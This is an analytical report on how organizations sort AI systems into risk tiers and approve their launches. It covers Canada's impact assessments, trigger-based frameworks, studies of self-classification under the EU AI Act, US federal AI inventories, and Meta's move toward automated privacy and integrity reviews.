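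Departments first complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when some of the mitigation may not exist yet and many questions are about what the team *will* do. They complete it again before the system goes into use, when the questions are about what the team *has* done. If the housing team had promised an appeal process and never set it up, it would lose those points the second time, and probably the deduction too.

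The rule for missing information is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so a team that has never looked for a problem can score lower than a team that looked and found one. A few questions offer "unsure" as an answer, including one about bias in the training data. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage teams to find out, but it would also push more systems into the upper levels, at least at the design stage, when much is still undecided.

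### One trigger or a total score

When points are added up, low scores on many questions can offset a high score on a serious one. A system that scored all 52 points for impact and zero everywhere else would have 31% of the maximum and land in Level II, moderate impact. A system with full marks in every other area and zero for impact would have 69% and land in Level III. Real systems don't score this way, because decisions with severe effects usually also involve personal data and complicated software. But the scoring does give more weight to technical matters, and a department can score more points for data than for impact.

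Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show the same tendency for a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits, of which there are about 300,000 a year. The department wanted to close those that the model predicted would make no difference, so that officers could concentrate on the rest. Under an older version of the scoring, the system received 30 points, which put it in Level I. Eighteen of those points came from the questions about data, including four each for using personal information, drawing on several data sources and connecting to other computer systems. All the answers about the type of automation and its effects, including effects on people's rights, health and income, added nine.

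Level I required no peer review, no public notice that the system was in use and no special approval. That may have been reasonable, because the model dealt with terminated or dormant claims, staff planned random checks, and an officer would do a recalculation for anyone who asked about their file. Still, most of the score reflected how the system handled data, and it would have changed little if the department had judged the effect on claimants somewhat worse.

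Trigger rules avoid this kind of dilution. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes such a rule for AI agents that organizations build for themselves. A team scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how closely people supervise the agent, how sensitive its data is, whether anyone can undo its actions and how many people a failure could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the high tier, regardless of its other scores. So does a rating of full autonomy, which means the user can only watch, on a separate five-level scale.

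One of their examples is a tool that advises decision-makers such as doctors. It scores 17 out of a possible 36, an average of 1.42. But it works with regulated data, which scores 3, so it goes into the high tier. An agent in that tier needs controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and perhaps board approval. The low tier needs little more than documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs.

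Liu and colleagues also calculate the average of the twelve scores, but it never changes the result, so ARC is a pure trigger rule. They say the average helps to separate the medium tier from the low one. But an agent qualifies for the low tier only if every score is 1, in which case the average is also 1, and a single score of 2 is enough to put it in the medium tier.

Such a rule puts many agents in the higher tiers. Liu and colleagues score typical examples of seven kinds of agent, and four land in the high tier, three in the medium and none in the low. Even a coding tool that only suggests the next few lines, which they elsewhere expect to be low-risk, ends up in the medium tier because it reads internal code and keeps some context during a session. More triggers also mean more false alarms. If a harmless agent had a 5% chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, and the dimensions were independent,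 it would have a 46% chance of reaching the high tier. With only three triggers, as in Microsoft's Sensitive Use criteria, the chance would be 14%. Real scores tend to rise together, so the true difference would be smaller, but in the same direction.

Liu and colleagues discuss the objection that ARC is too restrictive. They mention software that listens to medical consultations. Britain's National Health Service introduced it despite its high-risk features, and they say it has greatly improved efficiency. They reply that an early warning helps developers build safeguards, and that no number of low-risk properties should cancel out a high-risk one. That is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't address limited capacity, because an organization that puts four of its seven agents in the top tier still has to find someone to validate all four.

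Trigger rules also have the opposite weakness. An agent that scores 2 on all twelve dimensions and one that scores 2 on a single dimension and 1 on the other eleven both go into the medium tier. The first agent has some memory, reaches several internal systems, supervises other agents and takes actions that people can only partly reverse. Each of these is tolerable alone, but together they give a mistake many ways to spread. A total score would at least separate the two agents, at 24 points and 13.

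The best design is probably a total score with a few triggers that set a minimum tier. Canada, for instance, could keep its points but put any system with a "very high" possible impact on health or rights in Level III or above, whatever its total. There would have to be few triggers, or reviewers would again have to examine nearly everything.

### Facts, judgments and likelihood

A single wrong answer can put a system in the wrong tier. One of ARC's own examples is an agent that makes purchases and payments. Under the scoring guide, an agent with full authority to execute transactions should score 3 for the actions it can take. Liu and colleagues give the purchasing agent a 1, the score for an agent that can only read or advise, and place it in the medium tier. A 3 would have put it in the high tier. They may have had a more limited agent in mind, or they may have made a mistake. They acknowledge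 that users may interpret the scores differently, and their own table suggests that this is a real problem.

Factual questions leave less room for disagreement. Two people should give the same answer when the form asks whether an agent keeps information between sessions, and a reviewer can check that answer against the code. The same two people may easily disagree about whether an effect on people's dignity is "moderate" or "high". This is presumably why Microsoft chose factual questions for its automatic routing. The software can still route a launch wrongly if an answer is false, but someone can find the error later.

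Canada has made a few of its questions more concrete. The older form asked whether clients were "particularly vulnerable" and whether the stakes were "very high". The Government of Canada's 2025 wording drops the general question about stakes and asks whether the program serves "equity denied groups". The impact ratings are still judgments, but teams must explain how they reached them and, for the rating on rights, name the human rights frameworks they considered. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out that the process relies on self-assessment and that organizations do not always classify their own systems correctly.

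Facts have limits too, because they are only indirect evidence of the harm a company cares about. A reviewer may know that a chatbot remembers its users but not whether a lonely teenager will come to depend on it. Someone also has to think of the right fact to ask about in advance. A form written for chatbots might not include a question about controlling a computer, so an agent that can move files or buy things could pass as an ordinary chatbot. In 2025, Microsoft set up an Emerging Technologies program to examine capabilities such as memory and computer use before its formal policies cover them. A company that automates its intake needs something similar, since software can't detect that a question is missing.

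The wording of a question also determines whether teams think about how bad a harm could be or how likely it is. Canada's older form asked what the effects on people's economic interests "will likely be". Employment and Social Development Canada answered "little to no impact" for its benefits model, and explained that in the worst case the model would decide that nothing will change for someone who is owed a higher benefit. The answer makes sense for the likely effect, because most people would lose nothing. The newer form asks what the effects "may be". The same answer would be harder to justify there, since losing money you are owed can matter a great deal if you are out of work.

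Severity is usually a better basis for an intake question than likelihood. Before any testing, a team can often describe the worst harm its product might do to someone, but it has little idea how often the product will fail, which is one of the things the tests are meant to find out. If a team could lower its tier by guessing that failures are rare, it might avoid the tests that would prove it wrong. Microsoft's approach to applications from other companies fits this reasoning. Staff first check whether the planned use is sensitive or restricted. They then assess the likelihood and potential impact of the identified risks, and record any risk that remains and why they are going ahead.

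But no company can ignore likelihood altogether at intake. Almost any chatbot could, in some imaginable conversation, contribute to a psychological injury. If Microsoft applied its second criterion to every such possibility, most of its consumer products would need a Sensitive Use review. The word "foreseeable" keeps the number down, and deciding what is foreseeable means judging how likely it is, even if nobody writes down a probability.

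### When the product changes

A tier describes the product as it was when the team filled in the form. Suppose a company has an assistant that answers employees' questions from internal documents. It scores 14 in ARC, which puts it in the medium tier. The team then gives it long-term memory and access to regulated data, which raises two of its scores from 2 to 3 and its average from 1.17 to 1.33. That average still looks low, but under the trigger rule either change alone would put the assistant in the high tier. A trigger rule therefore responds more sharply to an upgrade than an average does, but only if somebody scores the assistant again.

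Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent's risk tier when its capabilities, tools or setting change. They also give a group of agents the highest tier of any member, because a risky agent can pass its mistakes on to the others. Adding a high-risk agent to a lower-tier group would therefore raise the whole group's tier, even if the other agents hadn't changed.

Canadian departments must update an assessment on a regular schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or belong to Levels III and IV. Carrying out the safeguards that a level requires does not lower the level. The department has to complete a new assessment with updated information, so a team cannot use the required safeguards as a reason to need fewer of them.

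Rules like these depend on someone recognizing a change. A team that replaces the model inside an assistant may think the product does exactly what it did before, although the new model may follow dangerous instructions that the old one refused. That team could easily answer no to "Has the scope changed?", but it is much less likely to get "Does this release use a different model, tool or data source?" wrong. If the inventory holds the team's earlier answers, software can compare them with the new ones and reopen the review.

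Users can also change what a product is used for, even if its developers change nothing. If people start asking the writing assistant about their medication, no release will prompt the team to fill in the form again. Only a scheduled review, or someone checking how people use the product, would catch this.

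## How accurately organizations classify their own systems

An intake form sorts launches correctly only if the product team answers it correctly. Microsoft publishes no error rate for its form, so the evidence comes mostly from researchers who applied the European Union's AI law to lists of systems, employers covered by a New York City hiring law, and US federal agencies that label their own uses of AI. This evidence suggests that systems are often put in the wrong tier, although it shows disagreement about tiers more clearly than it shows which classification was right.

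### Three sources of error

Software that plans staff shifts is a borderline case under the EU AI Act, whose main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. According to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, such software might be low-risk if it relies on predicted customer numbers, but could easily be high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics.

A team could misclassify its system because the rules are unclear, for example about whether an employee's past hours count as a characteristic. The person filling in the form could also know too little about the law or the data the model uses. Or the team could understand both and still prefer the low tier because it means less work and an earlier launch.

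Each cause of misclassification should produce a different pattern of errors. If experts with full information and nothing to gain still disagree, the rules are probably unclear. If the experts agree but product teams classify systems differently, the teams probably lack knowledge, and training or worked examples should help. Teams with an interest in a low tier should underrate their own products but not similar products from other companies, and should do so more often as the upper tier becomes more expensive.

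Classifying a system too low is weak evidence of self-interest on its own, though. Canada's rule gives unknown answers the lowest score, so an honest team with poor records would also classify its system too low.

### Systems that experts could not classify

The best-known figures come from *AI Act* (2023), by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. Its staff took 106 AI systems from a public library of examples and classified them under the drafts of the EU AI Act. They asked whether each system counted as AI, whether the Act covered or prohibited it and, if it wasn't prohibited, whether it was high-risk. They judged 19 systems (18%) high-risk, 44 (42%) low-risk and one possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

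The unclear cases were spread unevenly across business functions. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. A company's error rate may therefore depend heavily on which kinds of systems it builds.

Many of the doubts were about particular terms. The drafts treated some "safety components" as high-risk. But software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance is often not part of the machine, and appliedAI could not tell where the component ended. The drafts also covered software that allocates tasks to workers, without explaining how allocating a task differs from recommending one.

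Part of the 40% also reflects missing information about the systems. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) acknowledges that the descriptions were short and that some lacked the detail needed to classify the system. appliedAI was also asking the negotiators in Brussels for clearer rules, so it had some reason to report doubts rather than resolve them.

The database adds 535 systems that a team at the University of Kaiserslautern had classified, also before the Act was final. About one in ten of the combined 641 systems is unclear. If appliedAI's 42 unclear cases are still among them, the university team left only about 20 of its own unclear, or roughly 4%. The two sets of systems differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the unclear share also depends on how willing the classifiers are to settle doubtful cases. If an intake form accepts only "yes" or "no",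 the team has to settle every case, and the form doesn't record which ones were doubtful.

The institute later did a larger study under the final Act, covering 628 German startups and 2,451 uses of AI. A language model collected the uses from the startups' websites, five models voted on the risk class of each use, and two human reviewers checked the results. Each startup received the class of its riskiest use. The reviewers could not classify 69 startups (11%). Of the other 559 startups, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties, such as telling users they are talking to a chatbot, and 48.3% were low-risk. The institute did not consider an exemption in Article 6(3) of the Act that could take some systems out of the high-risk class.

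The fall in the unclear share from 40% to 11% doesn't show that the final Act is much clearer than the drafts. The systems and the method were different, and a startup with one clearly high-risk use presumably counted as high-risk even if its other uses were doubtful. Several of the remaining doubts were about facts. One startup sold battery-analysis software, and the software's class depended on whether it performed a safety function where customers installed it.

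Draft guidelines published by the European Commission in May 2026 may reduce some of the legal uncertainty. They contain general principles and examples of high-risk systems from various sectors, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The institute finished its study before the guidelines came out.

### What happens when several people classify the same system

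To measure accuracy, researchers need cases with a known answer. In *Tough Decisions?*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues gave eight short descriptions to 16 people, seven with a legal background and nine with a technical one. Four were "obvious" cases that the draft Act itself dealt with, such as a spam filter and a chatbot that people might mistake for a human. The other four came from published discussions of difficult cases. Each person classified four of the eight unaided, then the remaining four using a decision tree.

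On the obvious cases, people working unaided chose the right class in 21 of 32 answers (65.6%). With the decision tree, they chose correctly in 23 of 32 (71.9%). A difference of two answers is too small to show that the tree helped, especially since everyone used it second, after some practice. People with a legal background did slightly better than the others, but still got four of their 14 unaided answers wrong.

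Nobody in this experiment had a product to launch, so self-interest can't explain the errors. Participants chose among four classes and were wrong about a third of the time. The published results don't separate answers that were too low from answers that were too high, so readers can't tell from them how often participants chose a class that was too low.

Hanif and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Without the tree, alpha was 0.32 for the obvious cases and 0.23 for the difficult ones. With it, alpha rose to 0.44 for the obvious cases but fell to 0.09 for the difficult ones. If people had lacked only knowledge, guidance should have increased agreement on both. This suggests the rules are unclear for the difficult cases, though 16 people is a small sample.

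In a newer test, described in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems under the Act as amended in 2026. All five called a tool that ranks résumés high-risk. For a tool that outlines structures in medical scans and also predicts body statistics, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. The experts had already seen that software rated both tools high-risk, which may have made their answers more alike. The researchers chose the medical tool because its classification was open to dispute, so the split doesn't show how common such cases are.

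*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) is the study closest to a company's intake process. The researchers gave a web questionnaire based on the final Act to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 of the employees classify systems from their own work, while the other 67 used the questionnaire alone.

Some participants chose the wrong class because they misread legal terms. "Safety component", for example, means different things in different EU laws, so someone who knew the term from machinery rules could misapply it without noticing. Several of the 11 participants also misunderstood the question about prohibited practices, thinking about how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended purpose. That mistake would tend to put a system in too high a class, so it is hard to explain as simply a wish to avoid work.

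Of the 67 participants who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether another EU product law required an outside assessment. The answer can depend on the details of any of 20 laws. Participants rated access to an expert as very helpful, yet only about 9% clicked the button that showed an expert's contact details. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that unsure people may carry on with an answer that could be wrong. A company can't rely on unsure teams to click a help button, and might do better to let them answer "not sure" and send those cases to a person.

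The study gives no error rate, because nobody independently established the right class for each of the 78 systems. But it makes a good case that missing knowledge causes errors even among people who know their own product well.

### Language models as a second opinion

A company could ask a language model to check each team's classification. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), human experts and a model gave the same class to 90% of 138 uses of AI. In all 14 disagreements, the experts found too little information to decide, and the model called the use low-risk. If a company's model behaved this way, a team could get a low tier by writing a vague description, deliberately or not.

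The five models in the German startup study erred in the other direction. Their majority vote matched the final human label for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. It identified all 142 high-risk startups but also labeled 55 others high-risk, a false alarm rate of 13%. The absence of misses probably overstates the models' accuracy. The reviewers saw the models' label before deciding, so they may have accepted mistakes they would have avoided on their own. The count also excludes the 69 startups that nobody could classify.

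Other tests are less informative about real intake. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a model with access to the Act scored 0.85 out of 1 on high-risk scenarios, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. It had more trouble separating the two lowest classes, a distinction that matters less for safety. *TAI Scan Tool* (Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) reports that its classification tool was right on all four test scenarios, but a tool with 70% accuracy would get all four right about a quarter of the time.

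Models can also be too lenient later, when judging whether a system complies with the Act. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared ten models with human experts at making this judgment from a system's documentation. The best models came close to the experts' scores, but some tended to rate compliance higher. Judging compliance is a different task from choosing a tier, but a company that used the same model for both tasks could get results that were too lenient on both for the same launch.

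### When a low label saves work

None of these experiments gave people much to gain from a low classification, but New York City's Local Law 144 does. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the audit report, and post a notice with the job listing. Employers have substantial discretion to decide whether their software falls within the law's scope.

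For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Wright and colleagues accept that a missing report does not prove a violation. The share of covered employers that failed to publish an audit could be anywhere from zero, if only those 18 used software that the law covers, to about 95%, if all 391 did.

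Employers have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, since an audit costs money and may reveal bias. But an employer could also honestly misjudge the law's scope. To tell which happened, someone would have to inspect the software of employers that posted nothing and see whether employers with similar tools reached different decisions about whether the law covered them.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing problems with how complaints were handled and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A small number of known violations is therefore poor evidence that employers correctly judge whether the law covers them.

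US federal agencies leave a better record because they publish inventories of their AI uses and label each one. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared the 2023 to 2025 releases in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. The latest release lists 3,611 uses. The paper reports that agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9% of them, which implies a total of about 227. That is roughly 6% of the inventory, not counting high-impact uses that agencies had yet to deploy.

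A high-impact label brings extra questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. In 2024, agencies used the labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" instead, and the new category covers the same kinds of effects. Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that had either of the old labels to entries in the 2025 inventory. Of these, 228 became high-impact and 44 (16%) did not. Agencies put 16 of the 44 in a category called "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written reason. They labeled the other 28 "not high-impact", which doesn't require a reason, and gave none for 18 of them.

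The written reasons are often uninformative. All 32 Department of Justice entries in the "presumed" category used the same sentence, which restated the official definition. One of those entries, for a LexisNexis search tool, had identical descriptions of the tool's outputs in both years.

Similar systems also received different labels. The Bureau of Prisons and the Office of Justice Programs both listed PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, but only the Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact. The labels probably can't both be right unless the two agencies used the scores in very different ways.

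The clearest hint that self-interest affects classification comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs. After the April 2026 deadline for agencies to have safeguards on high-impact uses, the department completed its answers for most of its high-impact uses and moved the rest to categories that didn't require answers. An agency that wanted to save work would do this, but so would one that looked closely for the first time and found uses that had never belonged in the top category. The public record can't show which happened.

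Not all the changes lowered the burden. Of 1,045 matched uses that had neither label in 2024, 143 were classified as something other than "not high-impact" in 2025. The "presumed" category is too small to include all 143, so dozens of them probably moved to a higher tier.

Das and colleagues also cite an earlier GAO study, which found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it reviewed. Some wrong labels are therefore probably just careless mistakes.

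Canada's published assessments, such as the one for the unemployment benefits model, let outsiders check individual answers but don't always include the facts needed to dispute them. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied Canada's separate register of government AI and found that its entries emphasized technical capabilities and efficiency but largely left out staff training, human judgment and the handling of uncertainty. Outsiders would need those details to judge whether an officer is likely to catch the model's mistakes.

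### The case for trusting product teams

Product teams know facts about their systems that outside classifiers have to guess. The startup with the battery software could probably have said quickly whether its product performed a safety function for its current customers. Many of the systems rated "unclear" in the German studies might be classified if the people who built them answered the questions.

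A low share of high-risk systems may also be correct, because most uses of AI are mundane. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The German institute's study is compatible with that estimate, although the institute argues that its figure of 25.4% shows the estimate was too low. The 25.4% is the share of startups with at least one high-risk use, and the startups had about four uses each. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, such uses would make up about 6% of the 2,451 uses in the study.

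Organizations may even overstate the risk of their systems. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, to avoid legal trouble. It also reported, from its discussions with European institutions, that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. If both are right, the typical mistake under the Act would be to classify a low-risk system as high-risk.

These arguments justify letting product teams supply the facts. They give less reason to let teams choose the tier, because the employees Schnitzer and colleagues observed knew their systems and still misapplied the rules. Teams can also make serious errors while labeling a plausible share of launches as high-risk. Suppose five of a company's 100 launches are high-risk and its teams label five as high-risk. If two of those labels are wrong, the teams have missed two of the five high-risk launches, or 40%,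 even though the total is correct.

### Plausible miss rates

The German figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that teams classify every clear case correctly and put every unclear one in the low tier. Write H for the number of clearly high-risk cases, U for the number of unclear ones and p for the share of unclear cases that are really high-risk. The miss rate is then

pU/(H + pU)

| Share of unclear cases that are really high-risk | Miss rate with the 2023 figures (H = 19, U = 42) | Miss rate with the startup figures (H = 142, U = 69) |
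|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 25% | 36% | 11% |
| 50% | 53% | 20% |

Even if officials are right that most unclear cases are low-risk, the miss rate could easily exceed 10%. The calculation also leaves out mistakes on clear cases, and such mistakes were common in the experiment by Hanif and colleagues. However, a team that knows its product would have fewer unclear cases, and a cautious team would send some of them to review.

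The federal inventories give a similar order of magnitude. Agencies missed at least 16% of the truly high-impact uses among the 272 if all 44 that lost their label still belonged in the top category, and none if all 44 changes were corrections.

A miss rate of 5% to 20% therefore seems plausible for self-assessment under rules like these, though this range is a judgment rather than a measurement. The lenient form's 10% miss rate in the earlier queueing example falls within it, but the strict form's 2% looks optimistic unless somebody checks the answers.

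A company's internal form could produce more or less accurate classifications than these studies found. The studies mostly test legal categories, and factual questions like Microsoft's should prevent some of the misreadings that Schnitzer and colleagues saw. The studies also mostly cover whole systems, not changes to existing products. A company that chooses too low a class under the EU AI Act risks a penalty, whereas a product team that chooses too high a tier on an internal form may miss its launch date. Product teams may therefore be more tempted to choose a low tier than participants were in any of the experiments.

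## Fast tracks and automated approval

A launch in a low tier still needs approval. A company can speed that up by reusing an earlier approval, letting the product team sign off, releasing the product to a few users before reviewing it fully, or leaving the decision to software. Each shortcut depends on an assumption about the launch. If the intake form has put a risky launch in the wrong tier, the fast track is the last chance to notice the mistake before release.

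### Reusing an earlier approval

Reviewers who have examined one product closely can approve a similar one without starting again. Google's reliability engineers built a fast track on this basis for launches in a new country, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reduces some duties for models that resemble earlier ones. This approach assumes that the new launch matches the old one in every respect that affects its risk.

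Microsoft's image generators show how a company can check whether one model's safeguards still work on the next. While testing MAI-Image-1, Microsoft's developers noticed that it might draw children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. The next model, MAI-Image-2, used the same baseline safeguards. A filter that works on one model's images can fail on another's, so staff reviewed more than 2,000 images from the new model. Very few were potentially harmful, and those were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The reviewers found no pattern in them, judged the risk to be low and in line with the earlier model, and kept the existing safeguards.

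Microsoft reused the safeguards but not the test results. Reusing the whole approval would have saved more time, but nobody would have looked at the 2,000 images.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose an assistant gets ten updates, and reviewers fast-track each one because it differs little from the one before. By the tenth, the assistant may have a new model, long-term memory and web access, even though no expert has examined the combination. A company can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version that had a full review, rather than with the last release.

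### Sign-off by the product team

On some fast tracks, the product team confirms that it has met the requirements for its tier, and no reviewer verifies this. This process assumes that the team can judge its own work and will delay its launch if the work falls short.

In NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, points out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. The company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger says some past self-assessments became "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

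Sign-off is safer when the team has to attach evidence. If a team says it tested a filter, attached test results let someone check the claim later and dispute it if necessary. They also make a false statement riskier for the person who signs it.

Google considered giving its teams more of this responsibility in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The New York Times reviewed an internal presentation about a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who try to ensure that Google's technology is fair and ethical to approve new AI products more quickly. Google would also find ways for AI teams to conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take when releasing AI.

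The presentation is good evidence of what Google's leaders wanted, but not of what happened to the reviews. The number of AI Principles reviews more than doubled that year, but the reviews may have become shorter or more lenient.

According to its 2026 progress report, Google now sends models to a launch forum and applications through launch software and expert reviews. This is more formal than asking reviewers to hurry, but how strict it is depends on which launches the software can clear without an expert.

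### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a company offers a product to a small group, watches what happens and then decides whether to offer it to everyone. Staging can speed up the first release if the company does only a quick check beforehand and leaves the fuller review until it has seen the product in use.

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's email and scheduling agent, was in limited release from late March 2026 until June. During that time, the team collected feedback, looked for problems in real use and checked that the safeguards worked as intended. Cowork also had a Sensitive Use review, so its first check wasn't a light one. Microsoft used the limited release as an extra precaution, but a company short of reviewers might use one in place of a thorough review.

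The substitute works only if serious problems show up in the small group. Suppose an agent badly harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of harming nobody, in which case the company would probably go ahead. With a million users, the agent would harm about 100. A trial is much better at finding common problems, such as an agent that regularly misreads calendar invitations.

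The early users also need to resemble the later ones. Microsoft first released Copilot Health to selected US adults, the same kind of people who had taken part in its research before the release. That was cautious, but Microsoft would learn little from the results about how a 15-year-old might use the product. Business customers can differ just as much from later users. MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model, went to a select group of customers before Microsoft opened a public preview in August 2026, and such a group is unlikely to include the people most eager to misuse it.

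Finally, the company must be able to detect problems. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log for Microsoft 365. Another logging system had captured the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. With only the standard log, staff running a trial could have seen no suspicious access and wrongly concluded that there had been none.

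Even a trial that finds problems may not lead to a fuller second review. By the time that review is due, customers are using the product and the sales team may have announced a release date. A company could protect the review by deciding before the trial which results would stop the wider release.

### Meta's automated reviews

Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews. "Integrity" is Meta's term for matters such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

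Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision identifies areas of risk and lists the requirements for dealing with them. The team must verify that it has met these requirements before it launches. Under the old process, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach the company's billions of users.

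People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk and those whose teams ask for more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and NPR reports that product teams now decide when to have it. Privacy teams might also lose the authority to delay launches, according to a report in The Information that EMARKETER summarized. Meta's Irish headquarters still oversees products and user data in the European Union, so the change may affect European users less.

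Meta's system combines automation with sign-off by the product team, and a single omission can make both fail. If a team doesn't mention that teenagers will use a feature, the software may not list the requirements for teenagers, and the team can then truthfully confirm that it has met every requirement on the list.

Rob Sherman, who works on privacy compliance and AI policy at Meta, has described a more limited role for the software. According to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*, he wrote in June 2025 that the tool flags the legal and policy requirements that apply to a product but does not make decisions about risk. This may be compatible with NPR's account. If the software only lists requirements and no expert looks at the case, the product team decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

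### The case for and against Meta's system

A former Meta executive told NPR that faster launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" would increase risk because Meta would be less likely to prevent problems before they did harm. A current employee who worked on the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible" and said reviewers provide a human view of how things can go wrong. Another former employee considered the change self-defeating because outsiders examine every Meta launch and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

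Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". It also said that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person reviews.

The 90% figure is consistent with this. Most changes to a large app probably are low-risk, and a company with 95 harmless launches in every 100 could automate 90 without missing a dangerous one, provided it could identify 90 of the harmless ones. Meta's approach is harder to defend in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, where, according to the documents, it was also considering automation. Even there, some decisions are routine. Moving a button on a parental controls page is low-risk, but letting a chatbot flirt is not, and the quality of the system depends on how reliably it can distinguish such cases.

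Some of the outsiders NPR interviewed saw benefits in automation. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said that AI could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need to use more of it, with people checking the results. Krieger also thought the reviews could be streamlined, but expected their quality to suffer if Meta automated too much.

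Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), of the US privacy organization EPIC, make a more fundamental objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* They argue that AI can only repeat patterns from its training, so a system that learned from Meta's past reviews would copy Meta's past tolerance for risk and miss new dangers, which are the main thing a risk assessment should find. They add that a proper assessment has to consider who will use a product and in what circumstances, which can't be determined from technical details alone.

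Their first worry is reasonable if Meta trains the software on its old decisions, but the company has not described it that way. In his March 2026 account, Protti describes checking new products against a global library of policies and regulations. A language model can apply a written rule to a product it has never seen, but it is unclear whether it can spot a danger that no rule mentions. Meta could test this by giving the system descriptions of past products whose harms came as a surprise, provided the model had not been trained on accounts of those harms.

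Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji's best example also counts against human review. They cite an internal Meta policy that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the policy. Software that copied those reviewers would be dangerous, but the reviewers had already let the risk through. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji therefore want more than a return to human review. They want regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them, so that outsiders can find what insiders overlook or tolerate.

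### Meta's account in 2026

Protti presents the program as a way to help experts, not replace them. Experts used to spend hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start. AI now fills in key documents, finds the relevant requirements and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. It also helps Meta track changes in data protection law around the world and monitor products after release.

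Some of this automation could make reviews better as well as faster. A warning during development comes while the product is still easy to change, and software that scans the code may detect a use of personal data that the product team forgot to mention. But if the same software fills in the form and then evaluates the answers, a single error can pass through both steps. A busy team may also accept a plausible answer that it would not have written itself.

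Protti writes that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy. This sounds stricter than the process NPR described, although Protti also writes that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default". It is unclear whether experts check every case before launch, only some cases, or only afterwards. An earlier report, The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), suggests the last of these for routine changes. It says that AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later, while people would still review products with high or novel risks.

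Meta's volume alone does not rule out a human check of every case. At 1,800 privacy reviews a month, a 15-minute check of each would take 450 hours, about three people's full-time work. Fifteen minutes is enough for a reviewer to notice that a form describes a children's product as a general one, but probably not to discover that the form itself is wrong.

### Fewer reviewers under the same federal order

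Meta cut over 100 risk staff in October 2025, according to The Week, which drew on reporting by The New York Times. Protti told employees in a memo that the move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Meta did not publish figures to support this. The total size of the risk organization isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell what share of its reviewers the company cut.

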